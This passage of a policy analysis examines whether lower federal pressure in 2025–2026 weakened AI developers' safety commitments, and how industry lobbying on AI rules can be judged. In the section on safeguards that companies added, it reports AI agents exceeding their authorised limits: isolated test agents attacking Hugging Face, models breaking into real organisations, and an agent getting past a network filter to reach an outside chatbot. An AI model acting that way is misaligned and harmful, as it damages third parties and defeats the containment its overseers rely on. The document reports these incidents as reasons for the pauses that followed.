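- Federal pressure on developers fell. To show this, researchers need to know what officials asked for before and after January 2025 and, ideally, how likely companies thought a binding law was.
- Developers weakened their safeguards. This takes a comparison of the same safeguards at both dates, including any that became stronger. Published policies are only part of the evidence, because a company can change its practice without touching its policy.
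- The fall in pressure caused the weakening. This requires a reasonable estimate of what the companies would have done under a different president.

Federal pressure on AI companies fell in 2025. Companies no longer had to report their safety tests, and officials criticised those that wanted more rules. That October, David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, attacked Anthropic's calls for regulation. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pushes Back After Criticism From White House Official* (2025) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied within days and stressed how much the company agreed with the administration. Federal pressure had returned in another form by June 2026, when the Commerce Department forced two of Anthropic's models off the market.

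The cause of these changes is the hardest part to establish. Every American developer was under the same administration, so there is no unaffected group for comparison. DeepSeek also released R1, a cheap Chinese model that came close to the best American ones, on 20 January 2025, the day Trump took office. A company that relaxed a safety rule that spring could have been reacting to either event.

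### Google's weapons pledge

Google's 2018 AI Principles listed uses of AI that the company would not pursue. One was technology whose "principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly facilitate injury to people", according to the archived page quoted in Neowin's *Google no longer promises to refrain from using AI in military weaponry*. Another was surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms", according to TRT World's *Google quietly drops its promise to keep AI out of warfare* (2025).

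On 4 February 2025, Google replaced its list of prohibited AI uses with three general tenets. It now promises to respect widely accepted principles of international law and human rights, and to assess whether a project's benefits substantially outweigh its risks. Google could now build a missile targeting system, which the old principles automatically ruled out, if it judged the benefits large enough.

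Google's announcement, *Responsible AI*, gives two reasons for the update. One is that AI had become a general-purpose technology that countless organisations use. The other is a global competition for AI leadership, in which Google thinks democracies should lead and companies should support national security. A year later, Google (2026) said more blandly that the update reflected its latest understanding of the technology's opportunities and risks.

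Fortune (2025) noted that Google dropped the pledge just weeks after its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, attended Trump's inauguration. However, according to EPIC's *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025), Google had written the pledge after an outcry over Project Maven, one of its contracts with the Defense Department. The pledge was not a response to federal pressure for safety, and Google made it during Trump's first term.

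Other companies had also relaxed their military rules before Donald Trump returned to office. OpenAI removed an explicit ban on "military and warfare" uses in January 2024, and Meta opened its Llama models to American national security agencies that November. The armed forces wanted AI under both presidents, which explains these changes better than a decline in federal concern for safety. The new administration may have affected when Google relaxed its rules, since a company hoping for defence work had good reason to please it.

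On the same day, Google also tightened a different policy, its Frontier Safety Framework. The update included recommendations for stronger security against theft, a procedure for preventing misuse of dangerous capabilities, and a section on AI systems that deliberately undermine human control. Google would have had little reason to make these changes if it had simply concluded that Washington no longer cared about safety.

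### The commitments that Anthropic deleted

By early March 2025, Anthropic had removed several of its 2023 promises to the Biden White House from its website, including promises to share information about AI risks with governments and other companies and to research bias and discrimination. OODA Loop's *Anthropic quietly removes Biden-era AI policy commitments from its website* reports that The Midas Project, a watchdog group, discovered the removal and that Anthropic appeared to have given no notice. Promises about sexual images made with AI stayed on the site.

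Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark then said the company still intended to honour its voluntary commitments, according to People of Color in Tech's *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (2025). If so, the deletion changed only what the public could read on the site. Anthropic also kept its testing agreement with the government, which is one form of the information sharing covered by the deleted commitments.

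This change fits the political explanation better than any other in 2025. It happened weeks after the inauguration, and the new administration disliked research on bias. Competition with other developers does not explain it, because deleting a paragraph doesn't save money or make a model faster. But of the 2025 changes, there is also the least evidence that this one affected a safeguard.

### OpenAI's clause on competitors

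OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework on 15 April 2025. The new version allows OpenAI to lower its own requirements if another developer releases a model with dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards. The 2023 version had no provision for competitors' actions.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lets the company loosen the protections on a model if a competitor releases a comparable model with almost no protections, for example one that can guide a beginner through making a known biological weapon. To do so, OpenAI must rigorously confirm what the competitor has done, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and announce the change publicly. It must also keep its safeguards "more protective than the other AI developer" and share information to support that claim.

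OpenAI argues that such a release would raise the risk to the world whatever OpenAI did, so its own safeguards would prevent less harm. This is true of a weapon that anyone can already make with the competitor's model. The argument is weaker if OpenAI has many more users than the competitor, since some of them might never look for a dangerous alternative. The conditions are also less strict than they appear, because OpenAI decides for itself whether it has met most of them, and it can easily be more protective than a company with no protections.

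Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause, but the idea predated Trump's second term. Williams and Freund trace a similar provision through Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary published by the research centre GovAI. In 2023 Anthropic could relax its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency". The second version of the policy, which took effect in October 2024, allowed this whenever a competitor was about to pass a dangerous threshold without equivalent protections. That version was in some ways looser than OpenAI's clause, because it did not require Anthropic to keep stronger protections than the competitor.

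OpenAI's revision of its framework also loosened some commitments and tightened others. OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion, such as a model's ability to manipulate voters, as a severe risk under the framework, and moved nuclear and radiological weapons to a list of subjects for further research. It added AI self-improvement as a tracked risk and promised a written report on the safeguards of each model that crosses a dangerous threshold. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) presents the changes as a sharper focus on specific risks. The framework attributes the update to stronger models, more frequent releases, a growing number of developers and OpenAI's own experience, and does not list federal policy among the reasons.

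### Late and missing system cards

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its model card, a short system card, about three weeks later. The company told the news site TechCrunch that the first release was experimental. In April, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 in July and published its card in August.

A late card matters because people start using the model before outsiders can read its safety test results. Google's explanation was also weak, because the public could already use the model. But companies had published cards late under Biden too. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 and published its system card that August, a longer delay than Google's.

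The time spent on testing may have changed more than the paperwork. The Decoder mentions reports that OpenAI had significantly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. If the reports are right, OpenAI began shortening them between 2023 and April 2025, and Biden was president for nearly two years of that period. Shorter reviews alone do not prove that testing got worse, because automated tests could have made them adequate.

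### Anthropic's pledge to pause

The most important loosening came on 24 February 2026, when Anthropic published version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Earlier versions grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-3, for example, combines protecting a model's weights from most attackers with measures to stop people from using the model to make chemical or biological weapons.

Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from May 2025, if a model in training reached the relevant dangerous capabilities before the required protections were ready, the company would "pause training until we have implemented the ASL-3 Security Standard". If it could not protect a finished model even with temporary measures, it would withdraw the model or delete its weights. A footnote allowed Anthropic an exception if competitors were careless, but only if it acknowledged the overall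 risk and made a serious case to the US government for regulation.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.0, commits the company to delay a model in only two situations. Both concern "highly capable" models, which roughly means models that could automate or dramatically speed up the work of a top research team:

- Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It will then delay as needed to contain catastrophic risk, but only while it believes it has a significant lead.
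- Anthropic has strong evidence that all its competitors with such models can contain the risk. It will then delay until its own protections are as good as theirs.

Suppose Anthropic trains a model that needs protection against hackers working for a hostile state but cannot yet provide it, and a careless competitor is two months behind. Under the old policy, Anthropic would have had to pause or publicly invoke the exception. Under the new policy, neither situation applies, so Anthropic could continue. It would describe the risk in a Risk Report, a new document it has promised every three to six months.

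Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic did not lower any existing safeguard and kept its ASL-3 protections as an unconditional commitment. But it no longer commits to future protections, such as security against state hackers, and now only recommends them to the whole industry. Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to see it more favourably, partly because they had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause. They still worry that other developers, many of which modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's, will weaken their own promises without offering the same new reports.

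In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) blamed a combination of three factors: tests could not show clearly whether a model had passed a dangerous threshold, one company could hardly meet the highest requirements alone, and there was "an anti-regulatory political climate". Anthropic had hoped that reaching a threshold would help persuade governments and competitors to act, but it found that safety had yet to gain "meaningful traction at the federal level".

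This is the best direct evidence that federal politics affected a safeguard, but the mechanism differs from the background threat. Anthropic had wanted a law, since a pause sets a company back much less if its competitors have to pause too, so its reason for dropping the precaution was not that it had stopped fearing one. In the earlier model, a lower chance of legislation can therefore raise c, the cost of the safeguard, as well as reduce the value of avoiding a mandate.

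It is less clear how much of this a different president would have changed. Anthropic complained of slow government action over three years, nearly two of which fell under Biden. Congress passed no frontier safety law in that time, and the technical problems would have existed under any president. The policy discusses the problem of acting alone at greatest length. A president who supported legislation might have given Anthropic a reason to wait longer before rewriting the pledge, but could not have guaranteed that Congress would pass a law.

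The announcement also came three days before the Defense Department's deadline for Anthropic to drop its limits on military use. Despite the timing, the two events may not be connected. Anthropic kept those limits and lost the department's business, the new policy does not cover the limits, and a rewrite of that size probably took longer than the final stage of the dispute.

Anthropic (2026) has since revised the policy several times. In April it clarified that it remains free to pause even when the policy does not require it. Later that month it gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps oversee the company, the power to request an external review of a Risk Report and to approve the reviewers. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, which took effect in July, still separates the company's own plans from its advice to the industry.

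### Safeguards that companies added

Anthropic first activated its ASL-3 protections in May 2025, for Claude Opus 4. No federal law required them, and the administration was then trying to remove constraints on developers. Anthropic had estimated that meeting the security standard would take roughly 5–10% of its employees, and it also had to build classifiers to block help with weapons.

Anthropic was unsure whether the model had crossed the threshold, but it acted because it could no longer rule this out. It credits its own policy with forcing the work, which is plausible because the policy made the protections a condition of release. The security standard it met was demanding, but eight days before the launch Anthropic had narrowed it somewhat to exclude all sophisticated insiders and insiders working for a foreign state. Previously the standard had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised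 insiders". Anthropic argued that the dangers depended much more on users getting past the safeguards than on theft by the few employees capable of it.

The pauses of 2026 followed real failures. In July, OpenAI's agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) attacked Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 700 of the roughly 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had joined the attack. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on models it was preparing for release. According to its *Path to Astra* (2026), the company delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August.

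Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests. It wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. Its new policy did not require it to pause in such a case. Because a company can pause without a firm pledge to do so, the text of a pledge is a poor guide to what the company will do.

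The Press Trust of India reported that on 20 September an OpenAI agent got past a network filter during training and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI then paused all other tool-based training, testing and use of its most capable models. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to summer incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. On 28 September, Reuters cited a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

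Between these events, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) and committed Anthropic to embedding outside evaluators in the company. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to match this. Embedded evaluators could see training and internal use, which testers who receive only a finished model cannot. So far these are only promises. They came 17 days before the Accord, in which both companies agreed to outside auditors, so it may be hard to tell later which promise led a company to bring in an evaluator.

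Federal pressure may have contributed, because the companies tightened their safety practices after the administration turned towards intervention, and OpenAI had seen what the Commerce Department did to Anthropic in June. But the pauses came within weeks of specific break-ins, and Trump was publicly rejecting new guardrails in mid-September. The companies also had strong self-interested reasons to stop, because a model that breaks into a government website can lead to criminal investigations, lawsuits and the loss of customers.

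OpenAI's framework may also have mattered. The 2025 version requires OpenAI to halt development of a model with "Critical" cyber capabilities until it has specified adequate protections. On 7 August OpenAI said it could not rule out this level for its unreleased Astra model, and it paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stronger controls. Ignoring the framework would also have broken California's SB 53, so state law may have contributed to the pause too.

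### Testing the rival explanations

Google, Anthropic and OpenAI each revised a public promise within three months of the change of administration in January 2025. That timing fits the view that the change caused most of the loosening, but companies were also relaxing rules earlier. In October 2024 Anthropic extended the maximum interval between its full assessments from three months to six, because the shorter interval had led to rushed work. In the same update it removed a promise to protect its existing models against distillation, in which someone trains a copy on a model's answers. Competition and experience with unworkable rules can explain loosening that began before the election. They explain the cluster of changes in early 2025 less well, unless DeepSeek's release accounts for it.

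Companies also behaved differently from one another under the same president. Google dropped its limits on weapons, while Anthropic kept its own limits and lost its military business as a result. Anthropic strengthened its protections against biological misuse two months before xAI released a leading model without a model card. Federal policy alone cannot explain these differences. But they do not rule out an effect of federal policy, since the model described earlier in this report also predicts that companies will respond to it differently.

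The companies mostly attribute the changes to competition and stronger models, and only Anthropic mentions American politics. These explanations deserve some scepticism, because a company looks better blaming a reckless competitor than admitting that the federal government had stopped scrutinising it. Companies also have a reason to avoid criticising a president who can hurt their business. That the others don't mention Trump is therefore weak evidence that he had no influence.

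State and European law may have limited the loosening, though they can't explain why it happened. California's SB 53 was in force by February 2026, so Anthropic could not simply have abolished its safety framework. Anthropic now meets its legal requirements through a separate Frontier Compliance Framework and calls its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary. California may find it harder to enforce promises that appear only in the voluntary policy.

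The burden a safeguard placed on a company is the best guide to whether it survived. Anthropic kept the ASL-3 protections, which it found it could run at "reasonable costs", and gave up an open-ended promise to stop while others continued. Google kept and extended its rules on catastrophic misuse but dropped a ban that could have lost it defence contracts. This pattern fits the earlier model of voluntary action, but it does not show whether competitors, technology or politics increased the burden.

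| Change | Federal approach at the time | Company's stated reason | Explanation that fits best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google drops its weapons and surveillance pledges, February 2025 | Fewer constraints | General-purpose technology, global competition, national security | Competition and military demand; politics may have affected the timing |
| Anthropic deletes 2023 promises from its website, by March 2025 | Fewer constraints | None reported; it still intended to honour them | Change of administration, with no known effect on practice |
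| OpenAI adds its clause on competitors, April 2025 | Fewer constraints | A careless competitor would raise the risk anyway | Competition |
| Google, OpenAI and xAI publish system cards late or not at all, March to August 2025 | Fewer constraints | Google: an experimental release; OpenAI: not a frontier model | Pressure to release quickly, already visible in 2024 |
| Anthropic activates ASL-3, May 2025 | Fewer constraints | It could not rule out dangerous capabilities | Stronger models and its own policy |
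| Anthropic drops its pledge to pause, February 2026 | Fewer constraints | Unclear tests, political climate, cost of acting alone | Competition and cost, with politics as a contributing cause |
| OpenAI and Anthropic pause some training, August and September 2026 | Case-by-case intervention | Break-ins and the need for better controls | Incidents |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Case-by-case intervention | The model did not reliably stay within its limits | Failed internal tests, after earlier incidents |
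| Anthropic and OpenAI promise embedded evaluators, September 2026 | Case-by-case intervention | The industry needs to control its pace | Incidents, perhaps with federal pressure |

The last column is a judgement, and most of the changes have more than one plausible cause. The table also leaves out changes that companies never announced, which are the most likely to embarrass them.

### Repeated scorecards

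A scorecard that grades the same companies at intervals can show whether these examples are typical. The best known is the AI Safety Index of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against extreme risks from AI. Its staff collect public documents and send each company a questionnaire. A panel of outside experts then grades the company in six areas, including risk assessment, safety frameworks and current harms. The first three editions gave the American developers these overall grades:

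| Company | December 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | D+ | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | D+ | C− | C |
| xAI | D− | D | D |
| Meta | F | D | D |

No company had a lower grade at the end of 2025 than before Trump took office. This is evidence against a general collapse of safeguards in his first year, but not proof of improvement. The institute used 42 indicators in the first edition, 33 in the second and 35 in the third, and the panel's membership changed. A company can also gain credit by answering a questionnaire it previously ignored. Above all, the grades do not measure safety relative to what the models can do, so a company's grade can rise if its protections improve slightly, even when its models have become much more dangerous and the overall risk has increased. The third edition was also too early to cover Anthropic's dropped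 pledge or the break-ins of 2026.

Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index points the other way. It scores companies out of 100 on how much they disclose about their models, and the average fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025. But it too had changed its indicators, and it had added companies that disclose little. It also covers topics such as training data and energy use, so a company could lose many points without weakening any safeguards.

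### What a before-and-after study would have to measure

A good study would choose its list of safeguards before looking at the results and check them at several dates. Researchers could start with Wang and colleagues' scores for the end of 2024 and apply the same 30 indicators again. The study would need at least two measurements from Biden's term, because one could not show whether companies were already improving or declining. It would also need one from 2025 and one from after June 2026, when federal policy reversed. If federal pressure matters a great deal, safeguards should weaken after the 2025 change of administration and recover after the 2026 reversal.

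Most of the measurements should concern practice:

- the number of days between a model's release and its system card
- the weeks and staff that each company spent on testing before release
- which outside evaluators had access, for how long, and whether they could publish their findings
- the share of employees and computing power devoted to safety and security
- how often a failed test delayed or stopped a release.

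Researchers would have to compare each of these with what the models could do at the time, because two weeks of testing might have been plenty for a chatbot in 2023 but far too little for an agent in 2026.

A study that has no unaffected companies for comparison could instead compare safeguards within the same company. Suppose that safeguards the Biden administration had asked for fell from an average score of 60 to 50, while those that only customers had asked for fell from 60 to 57. The decline linked to the change in federal pressure would be 10 − 3 = 7 points. This assumes that both groups of safeguards would otherwise have changed by the same amount. That assumption could fail if a competitor released a cheap model, because companies under commercial pressure will probably cut the safeguards their customers do not notice.

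The study could also compare companies that depend heavily on federal contracts with those that do not, or American companies with European ones. But there are only five or six leading American developers, so one unusual company could determine the result. Anthropic would be a likely candidate because it appears on both sides of the record more often than any other company.

Companies hold nearly all the data on their safety practices. Congressional committees could demand it, and the auditors that companies are to hire under the Accord could collect it in a standard format. Someone would still have to reconstruct the figures for 2023 and 2024 from old internal records, which no law required the companies to keep.

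## How industry lobbying for looser standards is assessed

AI companies try to change federal policy as well as adapt to it. In the earlier model, a company that sees a 40% chance of a law costing it 100 expects to lose 40. Lobbying that cuts the chance to 30% reduces that expected loss by 10, whether the law would have saved lives or achieved nothing. A company's interest in a looser rule is therefore a reason to check its argument, but does not show the argument is wrong.

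### Lobbying, expertise and regulatory capture

Lobbying is any attempt to persuade officials to make, change or drop a policy. It is legal, and campaign groups and universities do it too. Expertise is knowledge that helps officials reach the public's goals, whoever supplies it. Officials often get both from the same source, because the developer who knows best how long it takes to test a model may also want the test to be short. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) quotes a former congressional staffer on a hearing where experts from a cryptocurrency exchange gave Congress useful information mixed with points that suited the company.

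One way to assess a lobbying claim is to ask whether others can check it. If a developer tells officials that a test takes six weeks and shows them the steps, another laboratory can repeat the test, but a warning that a rule will "kill innovation" can't be checked this way.

Regulatory capture is a much more serious charge than lobbying. It means that an industry has steered regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, think that critics make this charge far too easily. They ask anyone who makes it to do three things:

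- define the public interest in a way that evidence or argument could prove wrong
- show that policy moved away from that interest and towards the industry's
- show that the industry intended the move, and that its actions plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

Lobbying counts as regulatory capture only if the industry acts knowingly. A company that sincerely believes a rule would make people less safe has not captured its regulator, even if it is mistaken and gets its way. Showing that an industry benefits is not enough either, because almost every regulation benefits somebody. Carpenter and Moss cite an 1892 letter in which the corporate lawyer Richard Olney advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the law behind the Interstate Commerce Commission, because he expected the commission to adopt the railroads' view. The letter shows only what one lawyer with a stake in the matter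 predicted, though scholars have often quoted it as proof of capture.

Carpenter and Moss also distinguish degrees of capture. In weak capture, the industry reduces a rule's benefit, but the public is still better off with the rule than without it. In strong capture, the public would be better off with no rule or a completely new one. It makes more sense to repair a weakly captured rule than to abolish it, though critics often treat any capture as a reason to deregulate.

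The first requirement is unusually hard to meet for frontier AI. In ProMarket, Carpenter suggests measuring the public interest by the statutes Congress has passed, so an agency looks captured if it moves away from its statute towards what the industry wants. Congress has passed no general statute on frontier AI safety, so an assessor has to propose and defend a goal, such as hospitals and banks being able to repair serious software flaws before attackers find them.

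### How AI companies try to influence policy

Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with people who worked on AI policy in government, research and civil society, mostly in the United States. None worked for a company that develops general-purpose models at the time. The interviewees saw a list of ways an industry can influence policy and picked those they thought mattered most for AI. Two researchers then coded the transcripts independently.

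| Channel of influence | Interviews that raised it, out of 17 |
|---|---|
| Setting the agenda, such as which risks officials discuss | 15 |
| Direct advocacy, such as private meetings and dinners | 13 |
| Funding and steering academic research | 10 |
| Withholding or selecting information | 9 |
| The status of company executives and engineers | 7 |
| The media | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | 4 |
| Flooding officials with information | 1 |

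Most interviewees worried that industry influence would lead to weak rules or none at all. Only three discussed companies using regulation against their competitors, though that is the classic form of regulatory capture and the one critics of AI regulation usually mention. Most did not think the industry had already captured American AI policy.

These counts are a good guide to where to look, but they do not measure how well each channel works. An interviewee could easily notice a dinner with lobbyists but never hear about a call to the president. The list may also have prompted some answers. The interviews took place a year before Trump returned to office, so they describe lobbying of an administration that wanted more safety rules.

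Written comments to federal agencies are easier to study because anyone can read them. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examines 2,664 substantial comments on 40 proposed rules and requests for information about AI. For comments of the same length, businesses supplied less evidence than other groups, while universities, governments and civil society supplied significantly more research and legal sources. Earlier researchers had warned that companies could gain control over regulators' decisions by submitting masses of technical information, but the paper concludes that there is little support for the idea that comments alone let them do so.

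The study measured what commenters cited, not what officials believed or did. Even an agency's reply to a comment is weak evidence of influence. Tran and colleagues mention an analysis of 854 federal rules in which about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. Companies that can phone the White House may also have little need to write long comments.

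### Questions to ask about a lobbying campaign

Carpenter and Moss's test applies to a finished policy. For a particular campaign, an assessor can work through six more practical questions:

- What did the company ask for? A number or a clause is much easier to judge than a call for "balanced" regulation.
- Who asked? It could be a chief executive, a trade association, an investor or an official with ties to the industry.
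- Do the public and private positions agree? Wei and colleagues report that many companies that support AI regulation in public are much less supportive in private.
- What changed in the text between the drafts?
- What would have happened without the lobbying? Officials may have planned the change anyway.
- Is the argument sound on its merits, whoever makes it?

The answer to one of these questions doesn't settle the others. For example, a company may get exactly the change it asked for because it was right, and a dishonest campaign may change nothing.

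### The draft executive order of May 2026

Trump planned to sign an order on AI and cybersecurity on Thursday, 21 May 2026. The White House sent a draft to industry representatives late on Tuesday, 19 May, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). The next day it invited the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to the signing ceremony. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) reported that Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and David Sacks spoke with Trump between Wednesday night and Thursday morning. Sacks, a venture capitalist, had stepped down as Trump's AI czar in March but still advised him.

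*AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that the White House called off the ceremony about three hours before the start, when some executives were already flying to Washington. Trump told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects of it" and did not want to endanger the American lead over China. He signed a revised order on 2 June without a ceremony.

Much of this account comes from unnamed sources, but Axios and Semafor both report that the three men were involved, and Trump confirmed the postponement and his reason for it. The reporting is clearer about Sacks's objections than about what Musk and Zuckerberg asked for. Sacks argued that companies were already cooperating, that a federal review could slow them down and help China, and that a voluntary system might later become compulsory.

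Gizmodo's *Here’s the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* published the whole draft, so anyone can compare it with the final text that the White House published. Apart from small changes of wording, the two are nearly identical:

| Provision | May draft | Order of 2 June |
|---|---|---|
| Government access before a model goes to other trusted partners | Up to 90 days | Up to 30 days |
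| Company participation | Voluntary | Voluntary |
| Mandatory licensing | The section does not authorize it | The same clause |
| Who decides which models count | The director of the NSA, with a classified test | The same |
| Who chooses the trusted partners | The developer and the government together | The same |
| Commerce Department's role in consultation | Through the head of NIST | Through the Secretary of Commerce and the head of NIST |

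A source told Axios that Sacks had also secured a framework that was voluntary and covered only advanced models, and had pushed for the clause on licensing (Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026)). All three features were already in the May draft, so Trump did not add them as concessions after the calls. Sacks may have won them earlier, or defended them in late May against officials who wanted a compulsory system.

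People with a stake in the order disagreed about how much the cut to 30 days mattered. Sacks called it "a game changer", according to CyberScoop. Sean Cooksey of the lobbying firm BGR, a former counsel to Vice President JD Vance, called it a "minor win" and thought the final document was practically the same. Some industry officials had wanted 14 days, according to BGR.

The calls very probably caused the delay, because the White House would hardly have invited the companies' leaders to the signing unless it expected to hold it. Other causes are possible. One of Axios' sources said that Trump "just hates regulation", and Gizmodo cites a Politico report that some chief executives could not attend. These explanations are compatible with the calls having caused the delay, since a president who already dislikes a measure is easier to talk out of it.

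The reason for the final figure of 30 days is less clear. Officials were divided. According to the University of Georgia's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order*, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was reportedly among those who wanted Trump to sign, and senior aides then persuaded Trump that he could not put off a framework indefinitely. Officials seem to have accepted 30 days to get him to sign. Without the calls, the order would probably have kept the 90 days.

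Frazier and Rozenshtein accept that a 90-day review is a real burden, because a company that takes part releases its model later than one that does not. They also quote Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, who noted that developers had recently released six models in three months. If all six had qualified and each had spent 90 days in review, the government would have had about six models to examine at any one time. With 30-day reviews, it would have had about two. This is a serious argument for shorter reviews because CAISI is a small testing unit.

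The best objection to cutting the testing period to a month is that the draft's 90 days was a maximum. Officials could have finished testing an ordinary model in three weeks and taken the full 90 days for an alarming one. A month may be too short to find out what a very capable model can do.

How a shorter government review would affect defenders is even less clear. It can get a model to hospitals and banks sooner. If the public interest is to repair flaws before attackers find them, cutting two months from the review could help or hurt, depending on whether government testers or outside defenders would find more flaws in that time.

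The case therefore meets only part of Carpenter and Moss's test. The order's text moved toward what some in the industry wanted, and well-connected people probably caused the change. But there is little evidence that the change harmed the public, and even less evidence that Sacks, Musk or Zuckerberg thought it would. Carpenter and Moss also use "capture" only for regulation that industry redirects consistently or repeatedly, and this case involves only one order.

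The process is easier to criticize than the result. A few men who could call the president were able to object in private, and nobody who disagreed had a chance to answer them. In the same week, Steve Bannon and more than 60 other conservatives wrote to Trump asking for mandatory tests of advanced models, but they did not get them. Frazier and Rozenshtein predicted that a White House without a settled process would improvise under pressure and overreach. Three weeks later the Commerce Department forced two of Anthropic's models off the market within hours, which supports their warning. The episode also gives some support to Sacks's fear that voluntary cooperation would become compulsory, although the department used export controls and not the new order.

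### The estimate that preemption would save $600 billion

The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies, wants one national standard for AI in place of state laws. In November 2025 its chief economist, Trevor Wagener, estimated that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast reports that about $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue, which Wagener expects because companies would adopt AI faster. It adds that the figure depends on CCIA's own assumptions about adoption and productivity.

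Most of the total is tax on economic growth that has not happened yet, so the word "save" is misleading. Only about $39 billion, or 6.5%, comes from anything else. The table shows the total if the effect on tax revenue is smaller than CCIA assumes and that $39 billion stays the same.

| Effect on tax revenue, compared with CCIA's assumption | Extra tax revenue | Total |
|---|---|---|
| As CCIA assumes | $561 billion | $600 billion |
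| Half | $281 billion | $320 billion |
| One tenth | $56 billion | $95 billion |
| None | $0 | $39 billion |
| Slightly negative (−7%) | −$39 billion | $0 |

The case in the last row is possible because weaker rules could also slow adoption. A hospital or bank may wait longer to use a model if nobody has to report its failures. CCIA's argument holds only if state laws slow adoption substantially on balance.

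The federal government collects about 17 cents in tax for every dollar of national output, so $561 billion in revenue would require roughly $3.3 trillion of extra output over ten years, a little under 1% of everything the country would produce in that time. AI as a whole might well add that much, but it is much harder to believe that state AI laws alone would prevent that growth.

The estimate also covers far more than frontier safety. The same analysis counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which 131 became law. Very few of them deal with catastrophic risks from the most capable models. Even if the $600 billion figure were right, Congress could not use it to work out what it would gain by overriding the safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. The estimate counts only effects on the federal budget, so it leaves out any direct benefit of the laws to people, such as preventing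 an accident or a fraud.

CCIA's position may still be right, since companies do spend money on complying with different laws and a national rule could reduce that cost. But the estimate is advocacy, and officials can't rely on it as expertise, at least until someone without a stake in the answer has tested the assumption about adoption.

CCIA's conduct in the states helps show what it wants. It opposed Connecticut's broad AI bill, SB 5, at a hearing in March 2026 and asked Governor Ned Lamont in May to veto it, saying it risked "a fragmented regulatory environment". Lamont signed it. A group that cared only about uniformity should be willing to accept a strict national rule. The FRONTIER Act, as first introduced, proposed uniform federal duties on transparency, audits and incident reports. Representative Lori Trahan's office published praise for the bill from nine organisations, and CCIA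 was not one of them. Its absence is only weak evidence that it wants more than uniformity, and its response to a specific strict bill would be much better evidence.

### Lobbying budgets and election money

Companies that lobby Congress or federal agencies must disclose their spending every quarter. OpenAI reported $1.76 million for 2024, up from $260,000 in 2023, and Anthropic reported $720,000, up from $280,000. Meta reported about $24 million for 2024, but that covers every subject it lobbied on, and the filings contain no separate total for AI. According to a count cited by Wei and colleagues, the number of lobbyists working on AI rose by 120% in 2023, and industry had hired 85% of them.

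Disclosure filings miss some of the most effective lobbying. Executives who spend less than a fifth of their working time lobbying do not have to register as lobbyists, so the calls that delayed the May order could have cost nothing and appeared in no filing.

Companies and their owners also spend money on elections, including through super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. One super PAC, Leading the Future, opposes what it considers excessive AI regulation and started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. The Wall Street Journal named the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, among its backers. *Three Calls Killed America's Latest AI Safety Order*, a 2026 newsletter article, puts the industry's super PAC network at $140 million. Anthropic announced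 in February 2026 that it was giving $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

These sums show that the donors care about the outcome and expect elections to affect it, but not that the money changed a result. Suppose a committee backs 20 candidates, 17 of whom would have won anyway, and 18 win. Its success rate is 90%, but it may have changed only one race. A national swing like the one towards the Democrats in November 2026 makes the money's effect harder to judge, because it can make candidates win or lose regardless of what the committee spends.

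New York's RAISE Act shows how hard it is to tell whether lobbying weakened a law. Leading the Future ran attack ads against a sponsor of the act, according to the newsletter, and Governor Kathy Hochul then had it rewritten to resemble California's weaker law. The timing is consistent with the ads having worked, but Hochul said the original duties were too vague, and California's law was an obvious model for any governor who wanted a milder bill. A good test would compare what she asked for before and after the ads.

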